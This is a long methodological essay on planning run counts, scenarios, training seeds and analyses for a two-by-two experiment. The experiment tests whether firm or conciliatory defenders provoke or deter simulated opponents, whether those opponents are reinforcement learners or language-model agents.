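The factor of 16 depends on the assumption that the interaction is half the main effect. Gelman's follow-up post works through other cases. If the treatment effects in the two groups are 15 and 25, the factor is 16. With effects of 10 and 30 it falls to 4, and with 0 and 40 it is 1. The general formula is

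(2 × main effect / interaction)²

In the running example, the main effect of posture is zero and the interaction contrast is 0.60, so the factor is zero. There is no main effect to detect, however many runs the experiment uses.

Uri Simonsohn, on the psychology blog Data Colada, starts from an effect that a first study has already found and asks how many subjects it takes to show that the effect disappears under some condition. His answer is at least twice as many per cell as in the first study. If the effect drops by 70% instead of disappearing, it takes four times as many. Both figures follow from one formula. If the second effect is a fraction f of the first, the interaction is 1 − f times the original effect and has twice the variance, so the number per cell changes by a factor of

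2 / (1 − f)²

Simonsohn adds that a reversal may need only 30% to 50% more subjects per cell. By this formula, that range corresponds to a reversed effect about 15% to 25% as large as the original. For a full reversal, f is −1 and the factor is one half.

Nicolas Sommet and colleagues classified interactions into 12 types in *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, according to their shape and the size of the effects in each group. Schweizer and Köppel (2025), in *In Search of the Lost Interaction*, summarise the typical totals for 80% power:

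| Shape | Assumed size of the interaction | Total participants |
|---|---|---|
| Effect reverses | as large as a median main effect | 256 |
| Effect disappears in one group | half as large | 1,024 |
| Effect weakens in one group | between a fourth and a fifth as large | 5,575 |

Few studies are this large. Sommet and colleagues examined 159 studies from influential psychology journals and found a median power of 0.18 for interactions of typical size. Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. If half of all tested interactions are real, a result significant at the 5% level is correct 94% of the time when power is 0.80, but only 78% when power is 0.18. Schweizer and Köppel think low power helps explain why only 8 of 41 interaction effects replicated in a set of large replication projects, compared with 48 of 90 other effects.

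### Why a reversal is cheap to detect

If an effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors from zero, its estimate passes a two-sided 5% test about half the time. Another 0.84 standard errors raise the chance to 80%. The effect therefore has to be 2.80 standard errors from zero, and the number of runs per cell is

n = 2.80² × V / d²

where d is the effect and V is the sum of p(1 − p) over the cells in the comparison. For the interaction contrast in the running example, V is 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.86 and d is 0.60, so n is 7.85 × 0.86 / 0.36 = 18.8, or 19 runs.

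The next table keeps the security-seeking opponent's rates at 0.20 and 0.50 and changes only how the expansionist responds to firmness.

| Effect of firmness on the expansionist | Rates, conciliatory and firm | Interaction contrast | Runs per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and opposite | 0.70, 0.40 | 0.60 | 19 |
| None | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.30 | 79 |
| Same direction, half as large | 0.55, 0.70 | 0.15 | 303 |

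Posture effects add up in the contrast when they are opposite across opponent types, and mostly cancel when they are similar. From the first row of the table to the last, the contrast shrinks by a factor of four, so the experiment needs 16 times as many runs.

So few runs are enough only if the reversal is as large as the invented rates make it, and the two models predict its direction but not its size. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) shows that an evaluation that needs about 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement needs 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. Detecting posture effects of 0.15 instead of 0.30 would likewise take about four times as many runs.

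### Run counts for the running example

Nineteen runs per cell are enough to detect the interaction, but too few to reliably show that the two posture effects have opposite signs. The crossover test requires each effect to be more than 1.645 standard errors from zero in its predicted direction. The expected effects are 2.04 and −1.95 standard errors, so both pass only about 41% of the time.

With 40 runs per cell, the calculation is:

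- The security-seeking opponent's effect has a standard error of √(0.41/40) = 0.101. The standardised effect is 2.96, and it passes 90.6% of the time.
- The expansionist's effect has a standard error of √(0.45/40) = 0.106. The standardised effect is −2.83, and it passes 88.2% of the time.
- The two effects come from separate runs, so the chance that both pass is 0.906 × 0.882 = 0.80.

Requiring each effect to be significant in a two-sided 5% test raises the threshold to 1.96 and the number of runs to 50.

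Comparisons with the neutral posture need many more runs, because each covers only half of a posture effect. The hardest difference to detect is between the expansionist's rates under firmness and neutrality, 0.40 and 0.55. V is 0.24 + 0.2475 = 0.4875, so n is 7.85 × 0.4875 / 0.0225, or about 170 runs per cell. That gives 80% power for this one comparison in a two-sided test. The full prediction requires all four comparisons to pass the 1.645 threshold, which happens only about 63% of the time with 170 runs per cell. Raising that to 80% takes about 215 runs per cell.

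| What the experimenter wants to show | Runs per cell | Cells | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An interaction of any shape | 19 | 4 | 76 |
| Both signs, by the crossover test | 40 | 4 | 160 |
| Both posture effects, each at two-sided 5% | 50 | 4 | 200 |
| Any one comparison with the neutral posture | 170 | 6 | 1,020 |
| All four comparisons with the neutral posture | 215 | 6 | 1,290 |

The number of runs the crossover test needs depends mostly on the smaller of the two posture effects. Suppose firmness raises the security-seeking opponent's rate from 0.20 to 0.65 but lowers the expansionist's only from 0.70 to 0.55. The contrast is still 0.60, so 19 runs per cell are still enough for the interaction. But the crossover test now needs about 126 runs per cell, because it has to establish an effect of −0.15. The experimenter should choose the number of runs based on the smallest effect that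 would still matter in either direction.

### Mislabelled opponents

These counts assume that every opponent is the type its label indicates. If 20% of the opponents in each group instead behave like the other type, the security-seeking group's conflict rate is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.30 under conciliation and 0.48 under firmness. The expansionist group's rates are 0.60 and 0.42. The posture effects shrink from ±0.30 to ±0.18.

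If a share q of each group is mislabelled, both posture effects and the contrast are multiplied by 1 − 2q. The required number of runs then grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2q)², which is about 2.8 when q is 0.2. The actual increase is slightly larger because the mixed rates are closer to 0.5 and therefore noisier, so the crossover test needs about 122 runs per cell instead of 40. If the manipulation checks identify the mislabelled opponents and the experimenter replaces them, the experiment needs only a quarter more opponents.

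Mislabelling in only one group can be worse. If 40% of the agents labelled expansionists are really security seekers, and all the agents labelled security seekers are labelled correctly, the contrast is still 0.36. But the expansionist group's posture effect is only −0.06, and showing that it is negative takes about 850 runs per cell. If more than half the group were mislabelled, its posture effect would be positive.

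Errors in the postures further increase the number of runs needed. A commenter on Gelman's follow-up post argued that even a factor of 16 is too low, because experimenters rarely check whether subjects received the treatment as intended, and an interaction is affected by errors in both of its factors. Suppose 20% of opponents are mislabelled and, independently, the opponent mistakes a firm defender for a conciliatory one, or the reverse, in 20% of runs. The contrast shrinks to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of its true size, and the experiment needs about 7.7 times as many runs as it would without these errors.

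### Repeated runs of the same scenario

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) argues that language models can increase a study's sample size at almost no cost, and gives an example in which ten times as many observations raise statistical power above 99.9%. The calculation is correct for independent observations, but a thousand runs on one map, with one story and one set of payoffs, mostly show how agents behave under those conditions.

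Psychologists call this mistake the *fixed-effect fallacy*. Researchers commit it when they test people on a small sample of words or pictures and then generalise as though they had tested every word or picture. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) finds a similar mistake in studies that treat one output as representative of everything a prompt could produce.

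Ignoring the grouping can produce false positives. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) had three language models review the same code changes. In pilot data, treating all the reviews as independent gave a p-value of 0.044. Accounting for the similarity between reviews of the same change raised it to 0.19, and grouping by software project raised it to 0.25.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how reusing templates to generate school mathematics problems affects the spread of scores. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from 10 templates, with 10 versions of each. A 95% confidence interval that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time.

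For the conflict experiment, a *scenario* is one combination of map, story and starting position. Suppose the posture effect varies between scenarios with standard deviation D, and the experimenter samples m scenarios and divides the n runs in each cell equally among them. The standard error of the average posture effect is then

√(D²/m + V/n)

More runs shrink only the second term. With a D of 0.20, n of 200 and V of 0.43, the average for the two opponents, the results are:

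| Scenarios | Runs per scenario in each cell | Standard error | Equivalent independent runs per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.21 | 10 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.10 | 42 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.064 | 104 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.048 | 183 |

With five scenarios, 200 runs per cell give about as much information as 42 independent runs, which is barely enough for the crossover test. Even that is optimistic, because the analyst has to estimate D from only five effects. A t-test accounts for this by raising the one-sided threshold from 1.645 to 2.13 with five scenarios, or to 1.73 with 20.

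Even with unlimited runs, five scenarios would leave a standard error of 0.20/√5 = 0.089, so a two-sided test would have 80% power only for an average effect of at least 0.25. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports a similar limit. It tested 27 separate lineages of a harness, the software through which a model acts, and could detect an average gain of about 6.4 points. Unlimited repeats of each test would lower that only to about 5.9, assuming that repeated tests of a harness have a standard deviation of about 4 points. If the standard deviation were 8, unlimited repeats would lower the detectable gain to 2.1.

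Estimating D requires a pilot. In Qiu's mathematics problems, the template explained about three quarters of the variance, but in a set of programming tasks, the software project explained only 3% to 4%. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes the same bluffing game to two language models in three ways. One model bluffed at a rate of about 0.58 under every description, while the other's rate rose from 0.08 to more than 0.65 when the description left out the story. If every scenario appears in every cell, a story that shifts the attack rate equally under both postures does not change the posture effect, because the shift cancels out.

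*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) objects that there is no well-defined population of prompts to sample from, and that a trivial change in wording may turn the game into a different one. It proposes checking instead that results are stable across repeated games and across models. The objection is fair for arbitrary rewording, but an experimenter can define the population by stating how the scenarios were made. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) used 40 alternative versions of each game, with different stories but the same actions and payoffs. ChatGPT generated them by rewriting a base version, with two human-written versions provided. Results from such a set apply to scenarios of that kind, and an experimenter who tests only one scenario should limit the conclusion to that scenario.

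### Simulating the experiment before running it

The formulas above use a normal approximation and leave out some complications, such as opponents being mislabelled more often in some scenarios than in others. A simulation can include them. The experimenter chooses a conflict rate for each cell and scenario, simulates random attacks at those rates, and applies the planned test to the result. After 10,000 repetitions, the share of simulated experiments that pass the test estimates the power, accurate to about half a percentage point. Gelman, answering a reader, called simulation more trustworthy and flexible than a formula, but thought the formula useful for understanding what is going on.

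A second set of simulations should check how often the test finds a crossover when there is none. *Randomized Phase II Cancer Clinical Trials to Validate Predictive Biomarkers* reports both kinds of simulation for a two-by-two design with yes-or-no outcomes, using 10,000 samples with the interaction and 10,000 without it. When the test is for a sign change, the samples without a crossover should have one posture effect at zero and the other large, because false crossovers are most common in that case.

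The simulation needs a value for D, and pilot estimates of it tend to be too high. With 10 runs per scenario in each cell, chance alone gives the measured posture effects a standard deviation of about √(0.43/10) = 0.21, so a true D of 0.20 would be measured as about 0.29. The experimenter should therefore subtract the chance variance from the measured variance before calculating D. Small pilots are also unreliable. In Qiu's mathematics data, predictions of how much the grouping would increase the standard deviation were off by −38% to +20% when the pilot used 6 source questions, and by −11% to +16% when it used 15.

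### Fixing the analysis and the stopping point

An experimenter who can rerun the whole experiment overnight has many chances to find a false positive. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. Simonsohn's first guess is that so many underpowered interaction studies "worked" because researchers tried different subgroups, or dropped subjects and conditions, until something became significant.

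The remedy is to write down the analysis before the first run of the main experiment, and preferably to publish it. The plan should state:

- the outcome, the length of a run and the exact definition of each posture;
- the scenarios, how they were made and how many runs each gets;
- what happens to opponents that fail a manipulation check and to runs that crash;
- the test, its threshold and the predicted direction of each effect;
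- when data collection stops.

Stating the directions in advance also saves runs, because it justifies one-sided tests. In simulations by Sommet and colleagues, preregistered one-sided tests increased power by 21%.

The stopping rule matters because each extra test of the data is another chance for a false positive. Suppose posture has no effect on expansionists and a large effect on security seekers. If the analyst tests for a crossover halfway through and again at the end, with a threshold of 1.645 both times, the chance of a false crossover rises from 5% to about 8%. Raising the threshold to 1.96 for both tests brings the chance back below 5%, because each test then contributes at most 2.5%.

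An experimenter could therefore plan to analyze the results after 50 runs per cell and, if needed, again after 100. With the invented rates and independent runs, the experiment would stop at the first analysis 81% of the time and use about 60 runs per cell on average. Adding runs only because a result came close to significance is valid only if the plan allowed for it and set a stricter threshold.

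### Showing that posture has no effect

Simonsohn describes an experiment in which people found cartoons funnier when they held a pen between their teeth, which makes smiling easier, than when they held it between their lips. A second study tested whether the effect weakened if people held the pen only after seeing the cartoons. It had 21 people per cell but needed at least 62 by his rule. The interaction was not significant, and the researchers took this as evidence that there was none, but a study that small could easily have missed one.

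To claim that posture has no effect on an opponent, the experimenter needs an *equivalence test*. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest effect too small to matter. The test must then reject two hypotheses, that the effect is above the margin and that it is below minus the margin, each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between minus the margin and the margin.

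Suppose an opponent attacks in 40% of runs under both postures and the margin is 10 percentage points. With 50 runs per cell, the 90% confidence interval extends 16 points on either side of the estimate, so the test can't succeed even if the two observed rates are identical. It takes more than 130 runs per cell before success is possible at all. For 80% power, the number is

(1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.48 / 0.10² = 411

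The second value is 1.282 instead of 0.84 because the estimate can miss the margin on either side, so the chance of failure on each side can be only 10%. Widening the margin to 15 points reduces the number to 183.

Variation between scenarios can make the claim impossible to establish. If D is 0.20 and there are only five scenarios, the 90% confidence interval would extend about 19 points either side of the estimate, even with unlimited runs. An average effect near zero may also hide scenarios where firmness provokes the opponent and others where firmness deters it, so the analyst should report each scenario's effect alongside the average.

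## Running the experiment with reinforcement learners

A reinforcement learner starts with more or less random behaviour and, over thousands of games, shifts towards whatever earns more reward. An experimenter who uses one as the opponent sets its payoffs but not its response to firmness, which depends on the defenders it trained against as well as the one it faces in the test.

### Train, freeze, test

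The basic procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the defender's posture. In the invented game, this means choosing r, the chance that it resists an attack, and s, the chance that it strikes first, and leaving both alone.
2. Give the opponent the reward for its type. The security seeker has G = 0 and L = 10, and the expansionist has G = 5 and L = 1.
3. Train a new opponent from a random start, for a number of games chosen in advance.
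4. Freeze the opponent by stopping all further learning and switching off the random moves it made to explore.
5. Have it play a set of test games, or *evaluation episodes*, and record the share in which it attacks first.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with a new *training seed*, the number that determines every random choice the program makes during training.

An opponent that had learned never to attack would still attack in 5% of its test games if it picked a random action in 10% of them. If it kept learning during the test, the test would gradually turn into more training.

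A frozen agent with memory can still adapt within a game. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma against a wide range of fixed strategies. The trained agents adapted within each game to whichever strategy they faced. The experimenter should therefore clear the opponent's memory between games.

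Hammar and Stadler (2020), in *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, used much the same procedure on a simulated computer network. They trained an attacker against a defender that always strengthened its weakest point. The attacker's behaviour settled after about 500 of 10,000 rounds of training, and they measured its success in 100 games for each of five seeds.

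### When the defender learns too

If the defender also learns, and learns well, it ends up firm with expansionists and conciliatory with security seekers, which leaves two of the four cells empty. If it learns less well, some seeds produce firm defenders and others conciliatory ones. But whatever made a defender firm, such as a chance attack by its opponent early in training, may also have made the opponent aggressive. Posture is then an outcome of the experiment, so comparing firm with conciliatory defenders has the same flaw as comparing states that chose their own policies.

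The conflict rate may also never settle. When Hammar and Stadler let both sides learn, behaviour stabilised in some networks, but in one with weak defences it swung back and forth more and more widely. In *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2018), two simple learners playing a repeated Stag Hunt similarly swung between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. An experimenter could therefore record peace or conflict from the same payoffs, depending on when training stopped.

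Even when two agents' win rates against each other are stable, the agents may be getting worse against other opponents. In Singh (2026), *Territory Paint Wars*, two agents learned a territory game by playing each other. Over a further 4,000 games of training, one agent's win rate against an opponent that moved at random fell from 73.5% to 21.6%. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% because both had specialised in beating each other. Singh recommends regularly testing agents against a fixed opponent from outside the training.

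A learning defender is the right choice for studying which postures defenders adopt. To measure the effect of a learned posture, the experimenter can freeze the defender and train new opponents of both types against it.

### What the opponent met in training

To learn how an opponent behaves after long exposure to one posture, the experimenter trains each opponent against a single posture and tests it against the same one. The posture effect is then the difference in behavior between opponents trained only against firmness and separate opponents trained only against conciliation.

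A separate question is how an opponent that knows both postures responds to each. To test this, each opponent trains against a mixture of the two, sees which posture it faces, and plays test games against both. The posture effect is the difference in the same opponent's behaviour between the two postures. This design suits an agent that will deal with many others, while training against a single posture suits a rivalry between the same two agents.

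A tempting shortcut is to train opponents against firm defenders alone and then test them against both postures. The trouble is that their response to conciliation is untrained, as a very simple learner shows. Let its inclination to attack be b + wx, where x is 1 for a firm defender and −1 for a conciliatory one, and training adjusts b and w from a start at zero. It attacks with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(b + wx))

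Suppose training against firm defenders raises a security seeker's inclination to 4, so that it attacks them 98% of the time. Since x was always 1, training raised b and w equally, to 2 each. Against a conciliatory defender the inclination is 2 − 2 = 0, so the opponent attacks half the time, although it never met one in training.

The table gives the conflict rates for this learner when training always pushes the inclination to 4 or −4, whichever earns more.

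| Opponent type | Trained against | Tested against conciliation | Tested against firmness | Posture effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking | firmness only | 0.50 | 0.98 | +0.48 |
| Security-seeking | conciliation only | 0.02 | 0.50 | +0.48 |
| Security-seeking | both | 0.02 | 0.98 | +0.96 |
| Expansionist | firmness only | 0.50 | 0.02 | −0.48 |
| Expansionist | conciliation only | 0.98 | 0.50 | −0.48 |
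| Expansionist | both | 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.96 |

Opponents that trained only against firmness show a crossover in the predicted directions, even though they respond to conciliation at random. The result also depends on the arbitrary number used to represent conciliation. If x is 0 for conciliation instead of −1, the security seeker that trained against firmness attacks 88% of conciliatory defenders, and most of its posture effect disappears.

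Crossing training posture with test posture shows how much security seekers' behavior depends on their training. They attack 2% of conciliatory defenders if they trained against conciliatory defenders and 50% if they trained against firm ones. An experimenter who had trained opponents only against firm defenders would have seen the 50% rate and might have wrongly attributed it to lingering fear.

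Researchers who study cooperation already use a similar check. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) pairs independently trained agents in every combination and lets them play without further learning.

An opponent trained against a mixture of postures is prepared only for those postures. Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams for simulated battles. Teams that met a single enemy strategy in training won almost every game against it but did very badly against others. When training included several strategies, teams trained with two standard methods won about 60% of games against those strategies and about 20% against new ones. If the test includes a neutral defender, the training has to include one too.

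### Why the seed is the unit

In the invented game, a well-trained opponent makes the same choice every time it meets the same posture, so testing it 100 times gives the same result as testing it once. A conflict rate of 0.20 therefore means that one in five training seeds produced an opponent that always attacks.

Suppose five opponents are trained against conciliation and five against firmness, and each plays 100 test games. One of the first five and three of the second five always attack, and the rest never attack, so the posture effect is 0.40. An analyst who treats the 500 games per posture as independent calculates a standard error of 0.028, which puts the effect 14 standard errors from zero. But the independent observations are the five seeds per posture, so the correct standard error is 0.28 and the effect is only 1.4 standard errors from zero.

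In messier games, an opponent may attack in only some of its test games, but seeds still matter a great deal. Singh trained ten agents with identical settings but different seeds, replacing the learning partner with a random player in 20% of training games. The agents' win rates against a random opponent ranged from 55.7% to 93.9%, with a standard deviation of 12.6 percentage points. With 100 test games per agent, chance within the games would produce a standard deviation of only about 4 points, so it explains roughly a tenth of the variance.

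This makes some of Singh's other comparisons hard to interpret, because they rest on one seed each. An agent that received no reward for winning still won 87.1% of its games, above the ten-seed average of 77.1%. Four of the ten seeds were further from that average than this agent was, so we cannot tell whether the reward mattered.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) separated the two sources of variation in a task where a single agent had to find and pick up a ball. With 30 seeds for each of two kinds of agent, chance in the test games accounted for 25% of the seed-to-seed variance in the gap between them. Detecting a gap of 10 percentage points would take 11 seeds, and detecting a gap of 5 points would take 43. Testing every agent three times instead of once would only reduce the 43 to 36.

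A yes-or-no verdict on each agent was much less reliable. Reveron-Fonseca counted a task as learned if an agent's success passed a threshold in two consecutive tests. When the same saved agents played again, the verdict changed for 8 of 30. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of agents that learned the task would take 93 seeds. For the conflict experiment, analysing each opponent's attack rate is better than labelling opponents "aggressive" or "peaceful".

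### Guidance on evaluation

Researchers have known about the problem with seeds since at least 2018. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Henderson and colleagues (2018) changed only the seed and obtained learning curves that did not overlap. Colas and colleagues (2018) worked out how many seeds a comparison needs. Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found that comparing average scores from five training runs per Atari game gave false positives more than half the time.

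Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarter of training runs before averaging. It is a poor choice here because the few unusual runs it drops may be the ones in which firmness caused the opponent to attack. If each opponent either always attacks or always waits, the interquartile mean changes the running example's attack rates from 0.20 and 0.50 to 0 and 0.50 for security seekers, and from 0.70 and 0.40 to 0.90 and 0.30 for expansionists. The posture effects grow from +0.30 and −0.30 to +0.50 and −0.60.

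*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends plotting individual training runs and advises against reporting standard errors, because they describe uncertainty about the mean rather than how much agents differ. The crossover test still needs standard errors, but the plot is worth adding because only it would show whether a conflict rate of 0.50 means that half the opponents always attack or that every opponent attacks half the time.

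*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) recommends running 32 evaluation episodes at each test point while training groups of cooperating learners. Of the 75 main papers it reviewed, 4 did this. Only 26 reported the number of evaluation episodes, and 53 reported the number of independent training runs.

*Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarks, argues that reliably identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds or thousands of seeds per task. It suggests testing specific hypotheses instead. The conflict experiment does this, and it can use far fewer seeds because the spiral and deterrence models predict effects with opposite signs.

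Using the same seeds for both postures may further reduce the number of runs needed. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compared two policies in a simulated economy, using the same 22 seeds for both. The estimated effect on wealth inequality was −0.039. The 95% confidence interval was −0.052 to −0.027 when the analysis compared the policies within each seed, and −0.097 to 0.018 when it treated the two sets of results as independent.

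Pairing results by seed makes the estimate more precise only if seeds that score high under one posture also tend to score high under the other. If they tend to score low instead, pairing makes the estimate less precise. A pilot can show which is true for opponents that train against each posture separately. Opponents that train against a mixture play under both postures, so their results are always paired.

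### A full plan

The following plan is for the invented game and addresses both questions about training:

- **Types:** security-seeking and expansionist.
- **Training:** conciliation only, firmness only, or an equal mixture of the two, with the posture visible.
- **Seeds:** 40 for each combination of type and training, which makes 240 opponents.
- **Evaluation:** 100 episodes per opponent against each posture, or 48,000 in total.
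- **Main test:** the crossover test on the opponents that trained against the mixture, with one posture effect per seed.
- **Second test:** the crossover test on opponents that met the same posture in training and evaluation.

The crossover test in the running example needed 40 independent runs per cell, hence the choice of 40 seeds. This is cautious because it assumes that each opponent either always attacks or always waits. About 20 seeds would be enough if only half the variance in attacks came from differences between seeds. For the main test, pairing could also reduce the number to about 20, if every security seeker that attacks conciliatory defenders also attacks firm ones, and every expansionist that attacks firm defenders also attacks conciliatory ones.

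The expected result depends on how much the opponents train. Suppose each learner tries attacking and waiting equally often under each posture, then always picks the action with the higher average payoff. The exact probabilities give these conflict rates:

| Opponent type | Tries of each action | Conciliatory defender | Firm defender | Posture effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking | 20 | 0.26 | 0.91 | +0.65 |
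| Security-seeking | 1,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 |
| Expansionist | 20 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.69 |
| Expansionist | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

With 1,000 tries, the result should match the payoffs exactly. The standard error formula fails at observed rates of 0 and 1, but the analyst can still put an upper or lower limit on the true rate. If none of 40 opponents attacks, the true share of seeds that produce an attacker is below about 7% with 95% confidence.

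A learner this simple takes almost no computing time to train, but larger ones can take a lot. Reveron-Fonseca's first 60 training runs took about 6.5 hours on a laptop, so 240 would take about 26 hours. Hammar and Stadler's training runs took 4 hours each on a graphics processor, so 240 would take 960 hours. If training takes that long, it would make sense to run the main test first, since it needs only 80 opponents.

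### Faults and their signs

If both types attack every defender after training against a mixture, the first thing to check is whether they can see the posture. As with the hidden neutral posture, a security seeker that can't see which defender it faces does better by attacking. An expansionist in the same position does too, with an expected payoff of 1.5 from attacking and −0.16 from waiting. Opponents trained against a single posture will not have this problem, so comparing them with those trained against the mixture helps to identify the cause.

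A lack of memory can have a similar effect. In one of Gallego and colleagues' experiments, a learner could learn to cooperate with a fixed tit-for-tat player when it remembered the previous round, but not when it had no memory.

Bad luck early in training can also make an opponent attack. Suppose a security seeker keeps a running estimate of the payoff from waiting, and each new result counts for 10% of that estimate. Its estimate is 0 when a conciliatory defender strikes first, which gives it a payoff of −10 and lowers the estimate to −1. Attacking is worth −0.40, so it starts attacking. If its estimate for attacking doesn't change, it needs nine peaceful waits before its estimate for waiting is higher again. But if it now waits only when exploring, in 5% of games, those nine waits take about 180 games. Giving each new result less weight, or making the opponent wait in a fixed share of training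 games, reduces the problem.

The opposite fault is an opponent that was never struck first in training. A conciliatory defender strikes first in only 2% of the games in which the opponent waits, so there is a 36% chance that 50 waits pass without a strike. Missing those strikes does little harm here, because the security seeker should wait anyway. The fault is more serious if an opponent always attacks a firm defender before the defender can strike, or if strikes come only late in long games. The log should therefore count the first strikes each opponent suffered in training. Another sign of the fault is that raising L from 1 to 10 doesn't change the opponent's behaviour.

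If agents have trained too little, their conflict rates will still change when training continues. In the plan above, about a quarter of security seekers attacked conciliatory defenders when they had tried each action only 20 times. Testing copies saved at several points in training will show whether the rates are still changing. Singh attributed the weak results of the two worst seeds out of ten to slow learning because their overall win rates in training were still rising. This is weak evidence because those rates came from games between agents that were learning together, and the win rate between such agents had earlier failed to reveal the collapse.

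Some opponents may never start learning. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for agents that play competitive Pokémon, notes that a learner with a random start may struggle to earn any reward against a strong opponent. It therefore starts with an agent that imitates existing play. In the conflict experiment, such an agent could already have a habit of attacking, so every cell should use the same starting agent.

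Rewards can also be on the wrong scale. A programming error in Singh's first version gave a bonus at every step instead of once, so total rewards reached 10,000 in a game where winning gave no reward. After 84,000 games, the agent beat a random opponent only 26.8% of the time. In the invented game, every reward should be between −10 and 5.

A learner may also respond to something other than posture, such as the round number. In Reveron-Fonseca's task, an agent with memory beat one without it by 25 percentage points, but most of the advantage came from counting steps. Giving the time to a memory-free agent of similar size raised its success rate from 65% to 92%. In a conflict game with many rounds, firm defenders that strike first end some games early, so an opponent could learn to respond to the round number. Giving every opponent a clock and showing the same posture at different points in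 the game helps to separate the effect of posture from that of the round number.

An opponent trained only in the main game may never have seen an undefended prize or a threat without a prize, so its responses to the manipulation checks would be untrained reactions. Every opponent's training should therefore include the checks, and each check should have its own visible marker.

### Has anyone crossed both factors?

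Two arXiv searches found no study that trains opponents with different aims and crosses those aims with the defender's posture. Two searches are weak evidence, and such a study may well exist elsewhere.

*The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2024), on ransomware attacks against a simulated network, is the closest partial match to this experiment. Its attackers trained against several defenders, including one that did nothing and one that saw everything the attacker saw. Its defenders trained against attackers with either limited or full knowledge of the network, then faced both kinds in 500 test episodes. The defenders trained against attackers with full knowledge did worse on average.

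That experiment crosses training with testing, as the conflict experiment should. But its attackers all had the same goal and differed in what they knew, so none of them could represent an opponent that attacks only out of fear. Galinkin and colleagues also don't report how many training seeds they used, so it is hard to judge how much of the difference between the defenders came from chance in training.

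## Running the experiment with language-model agents

When a language model plays the opponent, the experimenter writes a prompt that describes the game, its payoffs and how the defender behaves, and the model replies with a choice. That choice depends on the prompt, and models can infer things from the prompt that the experimenter did not intend.

Six arXiv searches found no study that gives language-model opponents different aims and tests each opponent against the same fixed postures, though one may exist elsewhere. Several published experiments contain parts of this design and show where it is likely to go wrong.

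### Why the posture needs a script

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models led rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Eight options were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when losing. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

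These games can't show how an opponent responds to a concession, because no model made one. More games would not help if the models still never conceded, so an experimenter who wants conciliatory defenders has to script them.

Payne also found that threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions. This figure supports the spiral model only if the same opponents would have de-escalated more often without a nuclear action. If they would have done so 40% of the time, the threats made matters worse, but if they would have done so 10% of the time, the threats calmed them. The models also chose when to threaten, so threats may have been most common in crises that were already getting worse.

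One result looks like a deterrence failure. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. Payne thinks its opponents escalated because they expected it not to respond. In games with a deadline, it was far more aggressive and won six out of eight. But the deadline games also used different scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

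An earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), also used free play. It ran 14-day simulations with eight nations, all played by the same model, varied the starting scenario, and scored how severe each nation's actions were. The nations had different objectives, but each chose its own posture.

### Floors, ceilings and differences between models

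Maxim Chupilkin's experiment in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* used a game almost as simple as the invented one. In each period, two agents choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. An agent does best by attacking while the other does nothing. Mutual restraint is second best, mutual attack is third, and being attacked while doing nothing is worst.

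With these payoffs, every agent has reason to attack out of both greed and fear. In the terms used here, Chupilkin tested only insecure greedy opponents, and a war between them is not evidence for either model.

Four models each played 20 games under each of four treatments, 320 in total. The table shows the share that ended in war. The rates for individual models follow from the totals Chupilkin gives with each model left out in turn.

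| Model | Baseline | Public messages | Three agents | Known end after ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 30% | 95% | 100% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| All four | 65% | 42.5% | 81.3% | 100% |

In the baseline game, firmness could have raised GPT-5's attack rate by at most 5 percentage points, and conciliation could not have lowered Sonnet's, which was already zero. Neither problem is visible in the average of 65%. Sonnet can attack, however, since it went to war in all 20 games that had a known end point. The experimenter should therefore run a separate pilot for each model to set its payoffs.

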